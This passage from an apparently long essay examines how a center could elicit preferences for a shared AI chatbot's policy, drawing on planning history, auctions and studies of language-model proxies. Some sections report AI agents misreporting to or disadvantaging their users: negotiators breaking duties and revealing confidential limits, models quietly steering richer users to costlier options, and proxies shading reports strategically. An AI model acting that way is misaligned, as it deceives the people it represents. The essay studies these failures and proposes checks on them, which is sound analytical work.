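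The center can prevent such losses by dropping the preset shares and basing each participant's payment on what the other two would buy on their own. Without the hospital, the other two would buy half an hour and gain €250. With three hours, the checking is worth €21,000 to them, €6,000 less than it costs. The hospital therefore pays the difference between that €250 gain and the €6,000 loss, which is €6,250. By the same calculation, the care home pays €2,250 and the clinic €250. All three gain, and answering truthfully is still the best choice for each, but the center has to find another €18,250 to cover the cost.

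The table compares the payments for three hours of checking, in thousands of euros a year:

| | Hospital | Care home | Clinic | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the checking | 19.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 | |
| MDP, equal shares and honest reports | 15 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| VCG, preset cost shares | 10 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| VCG, nobody loses | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | −18.25 |
| Green and Laffont, before refunds | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

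Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, notes that earlier research found that efficient outcomes are impossible if people can refuse to take part. He concludes that people should have this right if a malevolent ruler provides the public good, but that a benevolent planner can achieve efficiency without it. For a shared AI system, the answer would depend on how far people trust its operator, and a company that profits from the checking would be a poor choice to hold the power to make the clinic pay.

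The Fujigaki–Sato procedure is efficient, balances its budget and leaves nobody worse off, but it escapes this dilemma only by assuming that people are myopic. Tanaka and colleagues proved that if people's private costs can take any quadratic form, an iterative procedure that always finds the efficient decision must use Groves payments to make following its rules worthwhile over the whole run. Honesty is then each person's best choice as long as the others are honest too. Because a real procedure stops after a limited number of rounds, the center can calculate these payments only approximately. Tanaka and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if running more rounds can make the possible gain from cheating as small as the center likes.

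Green and Laffont's procedure applies a version of the Clarke payments round by round. Principals report marginal values, and the center raises the level at a constant speed as long as the reports add up to more than the cost. Each principal pays a preset share of the cost. If a principal's report is decisive, meaning that it changes the direction of the adjustment, that principal also pays for the loss this causes the others at that moment. In the pharmacist example, the hospital's report becomes decisive after two hours, and the hospital pays an extra €1,000 between two and three hours. The clinic never pays extra, because the procedure stops before the clinic's report could be decisive.

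This procedure doesn't slow down as the gap closes, so it reaches the best level in a finite time. But it requires people to be short-sighted and to ignore how their answers affect their own refunds. Ignoring that effect is more plausible in a large group. If the center destroys the leftover money instead of refunding it, the loss per person shrinks as the group grows, under some conditions on preferences.

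Aulong and colleagues simplify the questions further. In each round, people vote on whether to raise the level by a fixed step, and separately on whether to lower it, with the cost shared equally. The center doesn't announce the first result until the second vote is over, and it halves the step if neither proposal wins a majority. Honest voting is the best strategy in each round, and nobody has to name a sum of money. The result is efficient if the average and median values are the same, as they are in the pharmacist example. If the hospital's marginal value started at €14,000 instead of €8,000, the best level would be five hours, but the majority would still stop at three. Some people can also end up worse off. Requiring two-thirds of the votes would make this less likely, but it would also block some worthwhile changes.

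VCG payments don't protect a center from duplicate accounts. Take the earlier choice between a strict policy on drug doses, worth €10,000 a year more to the hospital, and a lenient one, worth €6,000 more to the clinic. With honest reports, the center chooses the strict policy and the hospital pays €6,000. If the clinic registers twice and each account claims a loss of €20,000 from the strict policy, the center chooses the lenient one. Removing either account wouldn't change the decision, so neither pays anything. Two separate institutions could do the same by agreement. The incentives therefore depend partly on verifying who is behind each account, as they also do in schemes that pay people for feedback used to train a model.

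### Advisers that can plan

Software that advises people on their answers makes it harder to defend the assumption that they are myopic. The patient strategy described above takes only a few lines of arithmetic if the center announces the gap after each round. The software can record every announcement, estimate how the others will respond, and calculate how much shading is worth the delay. A person who would never bother to do this for a €50 decision might tell the software to get the best deal and leave it running.

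The software may not need to plan explicitly. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) study firms that set prices using Q-learning, a method that learns the value of actions from past rewards. The firms observe only their own profits and never calculate an equilibrium. Chica and colleagues prove that the firms consistently charge more than the competitive price if certain conditions hold at the end of the learning period. Their model concerns sellers, not people reporting values to a center, but it shows that repeated play can reward learning software for a strategy that a one-round analysis would rule out.

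Advisers can also act like a coalition without any agreement between their users. If the hospital, care home and clinic all use the same model, it may advise each of them to shade its answers in the same way, and each recommendation can take the others into account. A center that checks for duplicate accounts would not detect this, because the three institutions are real.

The center can discourage advisers from planning ahead by ending the procedure at random. If every round has a substantial chance of being the last, a gain now is worth more than better terms later, and even a patient adviser should behave more like a myopic one. Combined with the Fujigaki–Sato rule, this would bring an adviser's best answer closer to the truth. But with a high chance of stopping, the procedure will often end before it gets near the best level, so the center gives up some of the possible gain in exchange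 for more honest answers.

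## Results from planning offices, simulations and laboratories

Malinvaud hoped that the French planning office would use his 1967 procedure with state-owned enterprises, and later with the commissions that represented each industry. According to Andreff, neither that office nor any other planning system ever used it. Other procedures were tried in Hungarian and Soviet planning, computer simulations, laboratories and government auctions, and when they fail, the mathematics was seldom the main reason.

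### French planners stop optimising

For the Sixth Plan (1971 to 1975), French planners rejected the idea of planning the whole economy. They adopted the FIFI ("physical-financial") model, which simulated how the economy would look in the plan's last year under different policies. They then looked for a version that met the government's objectives well enough, rather than the best one.

The French office couldn't revise prices as Malinvaud's center does, because the administration fixed public-sector prices and markets set the rest. Malinvaud's model also left out foreign trade, which French planners had come to see as the main limit on what they could do. FIFI needed no rounds of questions, since its equations represented the behaviour of firms and households.

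An AI developer has more power over its chatbot's policy than the French office had over prices, so the French case provides little evidence about whether a procedure would work for an AI system. It does suggest that an office that has a simulation may rely on it instead of asking people.

### Hungary runs out of time

In Hungary, Kornai and a team of volunteers got much further. After studies of single industries such as cotton and man-made fibres, they set out to calculate a national plan for 1966 to 1970. Their model covered 491 products and had 2,424 variables and 2,055 constraints. It divided the economy into 46 sectors, nearly all of them grouped under seven ministries. About thirty researchers and assistants worked on it, and another 150 to 200 people supplied data or advice. (In a separate exercise, Kornai and Újlaki (1967), in *Application of an Aggregate Programming Model in Five-Year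 Planning*, compared variants of the plan using only 18 sectors.)

The team had intended to use the fictitious-play method of Kornai and Liptak, but it converged too slowly on the computers available. So did Dantzig–Wolfe. The researchers replaced them with a shortcut that began from the official plan:

1. They looked at which national resources were scarce and which were left over.
2. They used their own judgment to change a sector's limits or its goal, for instance by giving it less labour and more investment.
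3. The computer worked out the sector's best plan under the new instructions and added it to the file of earlier proposals.
4. The computer then calculated the best mixture of all the proposals on file, including the official plan.

The result could never be worse than the official plan by the chosen measure, and Kornai found that three or four rounds could bring a substantial improvement. The team had time for only a few rounds, but one version of the plan raised consumption 5.2% above the official figure. Another saved 6% of the labour, and a third improved the trade balance with capitalist countries by $136 million. These gains were only calculated, and the country couldn't have had all three at once because they came from alternative plans.

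The team produced 22 national variants, but only after the government had approved its plan. Only some of the calculations for individual sectors and ministries were ready in time. Planners could still draw lessons from the rest, though Andreff reports that Kornai later felt mathematical planning had remained alien to the planning office.

The mathematical difficulty of solving large planning models has largely gone. By the early 1970s Hungarian planners were solving a new large model directly, without splitting it into sectors, and an ordinary laptop can now solve a linear problem with 2,000 constraints in seconds. But people still limit how many rounds of exchange are practical. Kornai expected real planning offices to manage at most two to four exchanges while drawing up a plan, however good their computers were. He also warned against judging ways of organising an economy by how fast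 the corresponding algorithms run.

In the Hungarian rounds, people supplied data for the sector models, and the models, rather than managers, then produced the answers. The project therefore tested whether a center could improve a plan from data it already held, but not whether managers would have kept answering truthfully as their budgets changed.

Before adding a sector's model to the national one, the team ran it alone and showed the results to industry experts, who could quickly spot figures that made no sense. An AI developer could add a similar check by letting the hospital review the preferences a center had inferred for it before the center combined them with everyone else's.

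### Soviet ministries withhold their figures

Soviet planners tried to collect live figures. In 1966 they began building an automated system around the Dantzig–Wolfe method, with computers in ministries and large enterprises connected to Gosplan, the central planning office. Andreff counts 1,050 computing centres by 1970. Forty-two industrial ministries and departments had joined by 1972.

The system worked well when ministries and enterprises sent it fictitious figures, but they refused when Gosplan asked for true ones to prepare a long-term plan for 1976 to 1990. For shorter plans, they continued to withhold information or send biased figures that would make their targets easier to meet. Andreff argues that handing over information also means handing over power to make decisions, and that the ministries would not accept this.

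The same software had run on the invented figures, so incentives and politics caused the breakdown. Testing an AI procedure on made-up principals can find errors in the equations, but nobody in such a test has anything to lose by answering. A real hospital that shares a chatbot with its competitors might well hesitate to reveal how much it would pay for a change.

Soviet enterprises also lied about what they had already produced. According to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), they did so because a factory director typically lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary if monthly output fell even one percentage point short of the plan. Many directors met their targets by adding fictional goods to their reports, a practice so familiar that Russian had a word for the additions, *pripiski*.

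A supplier usually needed the buyer's help to falsify its figures, because a buyer who had paid for missing goods would notice. Local officials often helped too, because their careers depended on the same figures. Checking one participant's report against another's therefore failed when both gained from the lie.

The state did punish some offenders. After a secret decree in 1946, courts held 160 trials in about nine months, and 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first four months were convicted. But Harrison found only 101 complaints of this kind of fraud among those that the Communist Party's control commission investigated from 1943 to 1962. The commission upheld 88 of them. These figures include only frauds that came to light, so they don't show how common fraud was.

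The most famous case began when Nikita Khrushchev called for Soviet meat consumption per person to match that of the United States by 1965, which required annual deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party secretary of Riazan province, promised spectacular increases, and for a time the reports showed them. Officials slaughtered livestock on a huge scale, counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces, and included meat not yet delivered. The scheme collapsed in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

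This was a failure of execution as well as incentives, since even a perfect plan would have been useless if nobody could tell whether enterprises had followed it. Shared AI systems have a similar weakness, because participants may be unable to tell whether the center does what it agreed to do. The hospital, care home and clinic might pay for three hours of checking a day and have no way to see whether the operator provides them. To find out, they would need records that the operator doesn't control.

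### How good reports raise the next target

*Pripiski* made output look larger than it was. The *ratchet effect* gave managers a reason to keep real output down, because planners responded to a good year by setting a harder target for the next one.

Suppose a factory earns a bonus of 100 roubles for every tonne above its target, and each year the planners move the target halfway toward what the factory has just produced. An extra tonne this year earns 100 roubles but raises next year's target by half a tonne, the following year's by a quarter, and so on, which costs the factory 50 roubles, then 25, then 12.50. If output in those years stays the same and above target, the losses add up to 100 roubles, so a patient manager gains nothing for the work of producing the extra tonne.

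The same reasoning affects what managers say while a plan is still under discussion. Kornai describes managers asking for more resources than they needed and promising less than they could deliver. The center knew this and set demanding targets to compensate, so an honest manager would have been given an impossible target.

An AI system that repeats its procedure every year could also create a ratchet. Suppose the clinic admits this year that stricter refusals would cost it only €1,000, when the center had expected €2,000. If the center uses that answer to offer the clinic less next year, the clinic will regret having been honest. The center could promise to forget old answers, but it would then lose the savings from storing them, and the promise would work only if the clinic believed it.

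This resembles the Soviet case more closely for some principals than for others. A person who spends two minutes a year on a survey about chatbots has little reason to plan ahead, but a company whose revenue depends on the chatbot's policy is much more like a Soviet ministry.

### Sixty thousand simulated councils

The economists Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel have proposed replacing both markets and central planning with an annual exchange of proposals among councils. In *Participatory Planning*, Hahnel (2021) describes a board that announces provisional prices, which estimate what each good and resource costs society. Neighbourhood councils propose what to consume, and workers' councils propose what to produce and which inputs to use. The board then adjusts the prices, much as Lange's planning board would, and asks the councils for new proposals.

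Councils also approve or reject one another's proposals. A production proposal should be worth more than its inputs, and a neighbourhood's request should cost no more than its members' efforts and special needs justify. Only the council that made a rejected proposal can revise it.

Critics objected that this would take too many rounds. *Computer Simulations of Participatory Planning* tests the objection in an economy with 30,000 consumer councils, 30,000 worker councils and 600 kinds of goods and inputs, including 100 public goods. If v is the shortage or surplus of a good as a fraction, its price changes by the fraction

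v × (1.05 − 0.5ᵛ),

except that the first v can't exceed 0.25. A 25% shortage raises the price by about 5%, while a 5% shortage raises it by only 0.4%. The small steps near the end help to keep prices from overshooting.

The researchers ran each version 40 times:

| Starting prices | Largest imbalance allowed | Rounds needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5% | 11–13 | 11.9 |
| All equal | 3% | 18–22 | 19.2 |
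| Last year's, after changes in technology and tastes | 5% | 5–8 | 6.6 |

Starting from last year's prices nearly halved the number of rounds. The simulated changes in technology were fairly large, enough to raise total output by about 2.4%. Hahnel concludes that real councils could finish the process in December and start the new plan on 1 January.

The results are good evidence that many participants need not require many rounds. They are weaker evidence that people could do the work. Each consumer council in the simulation answers with 200 quantities per round, or about 2,400 over twelve rounds, and the program treats its 1,000 members as a single decision-maker. The program also omits the step in which councils vote on one another's proposals.

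The program has every council report honestly. Each council takes the current prices as given, calculates what would be best for it and reports the result. Assuming honesty may be reasonable for ordinary goods, since one council among 30,000 can hardly move the price of shoes. For public goods, large numbers make the assumption less safe, because a council that understates its interest still gets the good and its own report barely affects how much is provided.

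The simulated preferences are convenient too. Consumer councils divide their spending among goods in fixed proportions, so a rise in the price of one good never reduces their demand for another. The circling prices in Scarf's example depended on consumers who wanted goods in combination. A developer could use simulations like these to choose a price rule or a step size for an AI system, but would have to add less convenient preferences and dishonest participants before trusting the number of rounds the simulations take.

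### Small groups with real money

Laboratory experiments ran such procedures with real people. In the 1970s the economist Vernon Smith tested an auction for public goods in which each member of a group proposed a quantity and offered a contribution toward the cost per unit. The center averaged the quantities and told each member how much of the cost the others' offers did not cover. The group got the good only if everyone accepted the result.

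Loehman, Kiser and Rassenti (2013), in *Cost Share Adjustment Processes for Cooperative Group Decisions about Shared Goods*, credit Smith's experiments with showing that free riding need not be devastating. They built on his work at the University of Arizona between 1996 and 2000. In their designs, a computer adjusted both the level of a shared good and each member's share of the cost until the group could agree. Unlike most theory, these designs allowed for fixed costs and for unit costs that fall as the group buys more.

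*Testing a Coordination Process for Shared Goods* (1997) describes an early version that had a proposal phase followed by a vote that had to be unanimous. It offered no reward for revealing true values. *Cost Share Adjustment Process for Public Goods* compared four procedures among people with different budgets and rewards. In three of them, members chose a quantity after seeing their own cost schedules. The fourth used bids that resembled voluntary contributions.

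Loehman and colleagues concluded from their simulations and experiments that complicated rules meant to reward honesty can make it harder for a group to agree. A unanimous approval vote was simpler and reduced the effects of strategic behaviour. The pharmacist example suggests why the vote reduces these effects. If the hospital understates its values so much that the clinic would pay more than the checking is worth to it, the clinic votes no and the hospital loses the checking too.

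This is encouraging for three institutions that share a chatbot, but it won't extend to a thousand. If each participant independently has a 99% chance of accepting a good proposal, a group of five will agree unanimously 95% of the time, a group of 100 only 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost never. Larger groups would need a lower approval threshold, which could leave some people worse off.

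These experiments also spare participants from having to discover their own values, because the experimenter decides what each level of the good is worth to each participant and pays them accordingly. By contrast, nobody in the care home is told what slightly stricter refusals are worth to them. Laboratory results can show whether people exploit a rule when they know what they want, but an AI developer also needs to find out whether people can work out what they want.

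### Spectrum auctions

Governments have run one kind of iterative procedure for decades. In July 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold ten licences to use radio frequencies in a *simultaneous multiple-round auction*. In each round, companies could bid on any of the licences. The FCC then announced the highest bid on each, and the auction closed when nobody wanted to bid higher on any licence. The auction took 47 rounds over five days and raised $617 million. The next large sale of this type, which ended in March 1995, took 112 rounds to sell 99 licences for about $7 billion.

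Two rules made the answers informative. A high bid was binding unless someone else exceeded it, so exaggerating could be expensive. Companies also had to keep bidding on enough licences in the early rounds to be allowed to bid on as many later. Without this activity rule, everyone would have preferred to wait and watch.

Bidders still found ways to exploit the rounds. In a 1996–97 auction, US West was competing with a smaller company, McLeod, for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. US West suddenly bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. McLeod took the last three digits as a threat and stopped bidding for Rochester. The FCC later restricted companies to a menu of preset bids and, in some auctions, concealed the bidders' identities.

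Companies can also keep prices down without any signals by asking for less than they want. Suppose a company values each of two identical licences at $100 million. If it competes for both, the price will reach $90 million each and it will gain $20 million. If it settles for one at $60 million, it will gain $40 million. Principals who shade their reports under the MDP procedure do much the same thing.

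Some failures came after the bidding. In a 1995–96 auction, the FCC let small companies pay in instalments, and bids passed $10 billion. Several large winners then couldn't pay, and one, NextWave, spent years in court fighting to keep its licences. The auction had selected the highest bidders without establishing whether they had the money.

Spectrum bidders are a reasonable model for principals with capable AI advisers, because they have expert help, think many rounds ahead, and will sit through a hundred rounds if the stakes justify it. The FCC let them bid any number, which gave them a channel for coded messages. A center that accepts any number as an answer would give AI advisers the same channel, so it would be safer to offer a short list of possible replies and not publish who gave which.

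The auctions are a poor model for the decision itself. The FCC could sell licenses for Rochester to one company and for Iowa to another, and a company that won nothing paid nothing. The hospital, care home and clinic can't divide a policy on drug doses that way.

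## Letting a language model answer for each person

A company will take part in a hundred rounds of bidding when billions of dollars are at stake, but few people would go through that many to settle how a chatbot answers questions about drug doses. A *proxy* is a language model that learns one principal's preferences, usually from a short conversation, and then answers the center's questions on that principal's behalf. The clinic's manager might spend ten minutes explaining what the clinic needs, and the proxy could then report marginal values for any number of rounds.

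### From a conversation to a list of values

In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) built proxies for auctions in which people want combinations of items. The auctioneer, who is the center here, communicates only with the proxies. Each proxy keeps a list of packages and their values to its person. It gives an unlisted package the value of the most valuable listed package it contains. If the only package on Ana's list is a tent and a stove, at €9, then a tent, a stove and a lamp together also count as €9.

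Each round has four steps:

1. Every proxy submits its list.
2. The center finds the division of the items with the highest total listed value, and sets each person's prices equal to their listed values.
3. Each proxy reports whether its person is satisfied with the proposed package at those prices.
4. The proxies of dissatisfied people revise their lists, and the center starts again.

An older kind of proxy uses no language model and starts with an empty list. Suppose Ana tells it that she would prefer the tent, stove and lamp to what the center has proposed. The proxy asks what the three are worth to her (€9), then repeats the question, leaving out one item at a time. She values the rest at €3 without the tent, €2 without the stove, and still €9 without the lamp. The proxy therefore drops the lamp and lists the tent and stove at €9, so this one entry has taken five answers from Ana.

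The fastest of the new proxies begins with an open question. Its prompt describes the auction and asks the language model what to ask to understand the person better. In one example, the model asked a simulated bidder named Cecilia which electronics she wanted and the most she would pay. She mainly wanted an Apple Pencil Pro, for up to $120, and would consider adding an iPad.

The model then estimates what every other package is worth to Cecilia. The proxy cuts each estimate by 25% before submitting it, because an overestimate could make her pay more than a package is worth to her. When the center proposes a package, the model reports that she is satisfied, asks her what some package is worth, or asks whether she would prefer a different one at the current prices. Any value she states replaces the estimate.

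Huang and colleagues measured efficiency as the total value of a division compared with that of the best possible one. They counted how many exchanges with each person the proxies needed to reach 75%:

| Proxy | Exchanges per person |
|---|---|
| Older proxy, no language model | About 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
| Language model also estimates missing values | 4 |
| Language model also asks one open question | 2 |

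The savings came from the model's guesses about packages nobody had asked about, and from the open question that improved those guesses. Letting the model choose the questions saved almost nothing.

This kind of proxy can report that its person is satisfied without asking them, so the auction may end without proof that the division is the best one. To address this, a hybrid version returns to the older method of questioning after ten rounds and shrinks the remaining estimates by 5% each round. It eventually reached the best division, but took about ten steps longer than the older proxy to learn people's exact values.

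The test involved 27 simulated people, in groups of three, who divided six items. GPT-4o mini simulated both the people and their proxies. When valuing an iPad Air and an older pencil for Cecilia, it started with $600 for the iPad, estimated $80 for the pencil, and took 10% off the total because the pencil wasn't the Pro. A real Cecilia might object that the $80 already accounted for that. But $612 is the simulated Cecilia's true value by definition, and a proxy that runs on the same model is likely to estimate a similar value.

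The method also moves the counting problem from people to computers, because the proxy has to estimate a value for every possible package.

### Three hundred answers from one description

In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) study how universities assign courses, and their method avoids listing every package of courses. Wharton and Columbia's business schools use a system in which students score courses and pairs of courses on a form, and students often make mistakes. In the new design, each student also writes one description, in which they might mention that two courses overlap or that laboratory sessions should be in the morning. A language model acting as the student's proxy reads the description and answers about 300 questions on which of two schedules the student would prefer. A separate model learns the student's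 values from the form and these answers, and its uncertainty guides the choice of the next question.

In simulations, this raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3% over the form alone. When students answered 20 comparisons themselves, the gain was 14.2%. The proxy was right about 72% of the time when it was prompted to go through the courses, overlaps and useful combinations before choosing. Without those steps, it was right about 60% of the time, and the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

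A language model wrote the students' descriptions from numerical preferences, and the simulation gave every course unlimited places. The results therefore measure how well a proxy can learn from a thorough description. They don't show what happens when real students write brief, vague descriptions and compete for limited places.

### Tests with real people

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare results that a US heart-transplant system might produce. Each result consisted of six measures, including years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. After about 40 comparisons per person, an algorithm had found how much weight each participant gave each measure, with the value of a result being the weighted sum of its measures. The researchers then asked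 each participant ten more questions to test the weights.

Thirteen participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. For this group, the weighted sums predicted 82.3% of the test answers. Language models given the participants' earlier choices and explanations predicted at most 79.2% when they also received the fitted weights as a hint, and at most 73.1% without the hint.

Thirteen people answered ten questions each, and of those 130 answers, the weighted sums got about 107 right and the best language model about 103. The study can't establish which method is better from a gap this small. If the two methods differed on 20 answers, for example, with the weighted sums right on 12 and the model on eight, 20 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. Answers from the same person also tend to resemble each other, so the sample is effectively smaller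 than 130. The gap of 12 answers without the hint is harder to attribute to luck.

The task also favoured the weighted sums, because every option was a set of six numbers. Soumalias and colleagues found that their proxies were less accurate when a comparison depended on numerical trade-offs. Still, the heart study gives reason to doubt that a language model with a transcript is necessarily more accurate than a few explicit weights. A proxy could use the model to hold the conversation and a simple formula to answer for the person. The hospital could then check the formula's weights and correct any that were wrong, which is much harder to do with a transcript.

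A model may not learn much about a person from a short conversation. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted with a model for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded books for them. Each participant also ranked ten books, which gives 45 pairs. The agents matched their participant's ranking on 61% of pairs, or about 27, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly.

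### Model bidders and human bidders

Developers might also use language models as stand-ins for people when they test a procedure. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with published laboratory results in seven auction settings. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth. People tend to bid more than that. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model mostly bid less, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly the right amount, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku bid too much, as people tend to.

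Three of the five models largely reproduced which auctions people find hardest. Like people, they made larger errors when winners paid their own bids than when winners paid the second-highest bid. A developer could therefore use several models to compare two payment rules before trying either on people, but shouldn't use them to predict how far people will bid below what an item is worth to them. Because the researchers told every model what the item was worth to it, the experiment didn't test how well a proxy can work out what its person wants.

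### Errors that don't average out

If proxies make independent mistakes, a large group is forgiving, because one proxy's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. But many proxies may run on the same model. Let σ be the typical error of one proxy and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two. With n proxies, the typical error in their average report is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n).

Suppose 1,000 proxies each err by about €100. If their errors are independent, the average is off by about €3. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the average is off by about €32, about the same as with ten independent proxies, and adding another million proxies would barely reduce the error.

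The 25% cut that protected Cecilia from overpaying is a shared error of this kind. If proxies for the hospital, care home and clinic all cut their reported marginal values by a quarter, the pharmacist procedure would stop at two hours of checking instead of three, and the three institutions would together lose €1,500 a year.

Soumalias and colleagues found evidence that inaccurate proxies still help, but they assumed that the proxies' errors were independent. They replaced the language model with an artificial proxy that made random mistakes. This proxy raised the value of schedules by 26.5% at 70% accuracy and by 4% at 60%, but reduced it by 14% at 55%. The real language model was slightly more than 70% accurate, yet it raised the value by only 19.3%. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so this only weakly suggests that a language model's mistakes do more harm than random ones.

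*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models fill gaps in the same way. The four models it tested had to say which of two bundles someone would prefer when the person's ranking of single items didn't settle the matter. All four almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. If a thousand patients ranked clear advice about overdoses first and said nothing about trade-offs, their proxies might all choose a policy with that clause alone over one with the next 20 clauses.

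Mixing models from different companies wouldn't help with the bundles, but it might help with another task in the same study, where a person had compared only some pairs of items. On that task, two models tended to give answers that the comparisons didn't support, while the other two were too quick to conclude that there was no answer.

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, found a similar pattern in models from different companies. They gave 13 models access to the invented emails and profiles of 32 users who made the same requests for flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer users. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models largely agreed on which users should get them, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95.

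This may partly reflect a reasonable guess that richer people will pay for comfort, so the correlations don't measure only shared error. In a clearer test, where users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the difference was only about $20. In a procedure that adds up amounts of money, guesses like these would raise the amount reported for everyone who looked rich, whether or not they cared about the policy.

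### Whose interests a proxy serves

The company that operates the center might also supply the proxies. If it earns more from long conversations, it would benefit from proxies that slightly overvalue long answers, and individual users probably wouldn't notice. Priyanshu and colleagues found that models rarely told users about the trade-off when passing over a cheaper option. The steering in their experiments appeared without any instruction, so they didn't find that companies do this.

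A provider also learns what each principal would pay, and could use this against them in next year's procedure. Bisaha (2026) reports in *AI agents can save you money* that people who want the most from personal agents have to give more private data to technology companies with a mixed record of handling it. Principals would be safer choosing proxies from a company with no stake in the decision.

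Companies already sell agents that deal with other parties for their users. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) mentions Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone, and a Google service that calls businesses to ask about prices. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic, before releasing bargaining agents of its own, has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

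Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models in simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. To succeed, an agent had to reach an acceptable agreement, or walk away if none was possible, without exceeding its authority or revealing confidential facts. The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of cases, and 48% of the agreements they reached broke at least one duty to the user. A simple rule-based agent succeeded in 92%. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit to this agent's messages, the user's share of the available gain fell from 70% to nothing. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better with more.

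People with weaker proxies can also get worse deals without noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each and then traded their belongings without asking for approval. In two of the four parallel markets, the researchers secretly gave some people a weaker model. For example, the stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bike for $38. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. If the hospital could afford a better proxy than the clinic, the clinic might lose part of its surplus and still be satisfied.

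### Proxies that plan ahead

Like software advisers, proxies may plan beyond the current round. In a simulated online marketplace, Shah and colleagues' bidders placed 63% of decisive bids in the last period when the auction had a fixed end, but only 7% when late bids extended it. People on real auction sites show the same pattern. Proxies could also complete a hundred rounds in a minute, which removes the delay that discourages shading under the MDP procedure.

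The center could accept only proxies that answer from a stored description, which principals can't edit once the rounds begin. The hospital could then no longer adapt its reports, but it could still lie in the first conversation. With equal shares, small steps and honest answers from the other two, its best lie is to claim a starting value of €4,400 per hour instead of €8,000. This would raise its gain from €4,500 to €8,100 a year, still less than it could get by shading its reports round after round. But the final policy would now be inefficient, because the procedure would stop at 1.8 hours instead of three, reducing the total gain from €13,500 to €11,340.

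Proxies could instead make a one-round procedure practical. A proxy could estimate a person's value for each of the 1,024 versions of a policy with ten yes-or-no clauses. The center could then use VCG payments, and there would be no later rounds to plan for. The center would still have to deal with the budget problems of those payments and with any errors that the proxies share.

### Checking a proxy

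The most direct way to check a proxy is to have it predict a person's answers to questions it hasn't learned from, then ask the person. Ten questions are too few to judge one proxy. If each prediction has the same chance of being right, a proxy that is right 80% of the time will get six or fewer correct in about one test in eight, and one that is right 60% of the time will get eight or more correct in about one in six. Pooling results across many people gives a reliable average accuracy, but that average can hide a proxy that is inaccurate for one person.

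To find shared errors, the center should look at the direction of mistakes as well as their number. It could ask 100 randomly chosen people what a change is worth to them and compare their answers with those of their proxies. If the proxies share an overestimate of €30 and otherwise err by about €100 each, the average difference will usually be between €10 and €50. Subtracting this average from every proxy's report removes most of the shared error. This works only if the 100 people answer honestly, and each now has more influence.

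Participants' satisfaction is a poor substitute for these tests. In Project Deal, 28 people had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker one in the other. Of these, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's. Asking people to confirm a proposal is more useful for catching obvious mistakes, such as one agent buying an employee the same snowboard they already owned.

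A principal can also set numerical limits. In Liu's scenarios, the agent may accept some offers alone, must ask about others, and must refuse anything beyond a final limit. The hospital might let its proxy commit up to €12,000 a year, require it to ask about anything between €12,000 and €16,000, and forbid it to commit more. In the three rounds of the pharmacist example, the proxy would have to ask twice. Numerical limits seem to work better than verbal instructions. Priyanshu and colleagues found that a price cap nearly eliminated the gap between rich and poor users for most capable models, whereas a request for the cheapest option often did not.

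Principals also need a right to override their proxies, because they may change their minds or notice a mistake. If the clinic corrects a report before the round takes effect, the other proxies can answer again immediately, so the center can rerun the round. Later corrections should apply only to future rounds. Otherwise, a principal could raise the level of checking with a high report and then disown the report when the payment was due. Even this limited right lets principals adapt their reports again, which the stored descriptions were supposed to prevent. The center could limit each principal to a few overrides and look for patterns in them. If many principals correct their proxies in the same direction, the proxies probably share an error, whereas one principal who lowers its reports in every round may be shading.

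## Proposing shared texts instead of quantities

A proxy can report marginal values for hundreds of rounds, but much of a chatbot's policy consists of sentences rather than quantities. Suppose the hospital, care home and clinic have to agree on a rule about overdoses, and the current draft reads, "State the maximum dose and tell anyone who may have exceeded it to call a pharmacist." Because the center can't move a sentence toward the hospital's preference by a numerical amount, it can only propose another sentence and ask the three for ratings, rankings or written criticism.

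Language models make such a procedure practical because they can write a new draft in seconds and estimate who will like it. The planning theorems don't automatically apply to texts, though, because they assume quantities that can change in small steps and preferences that stay fixed.

### The Habermas Machine

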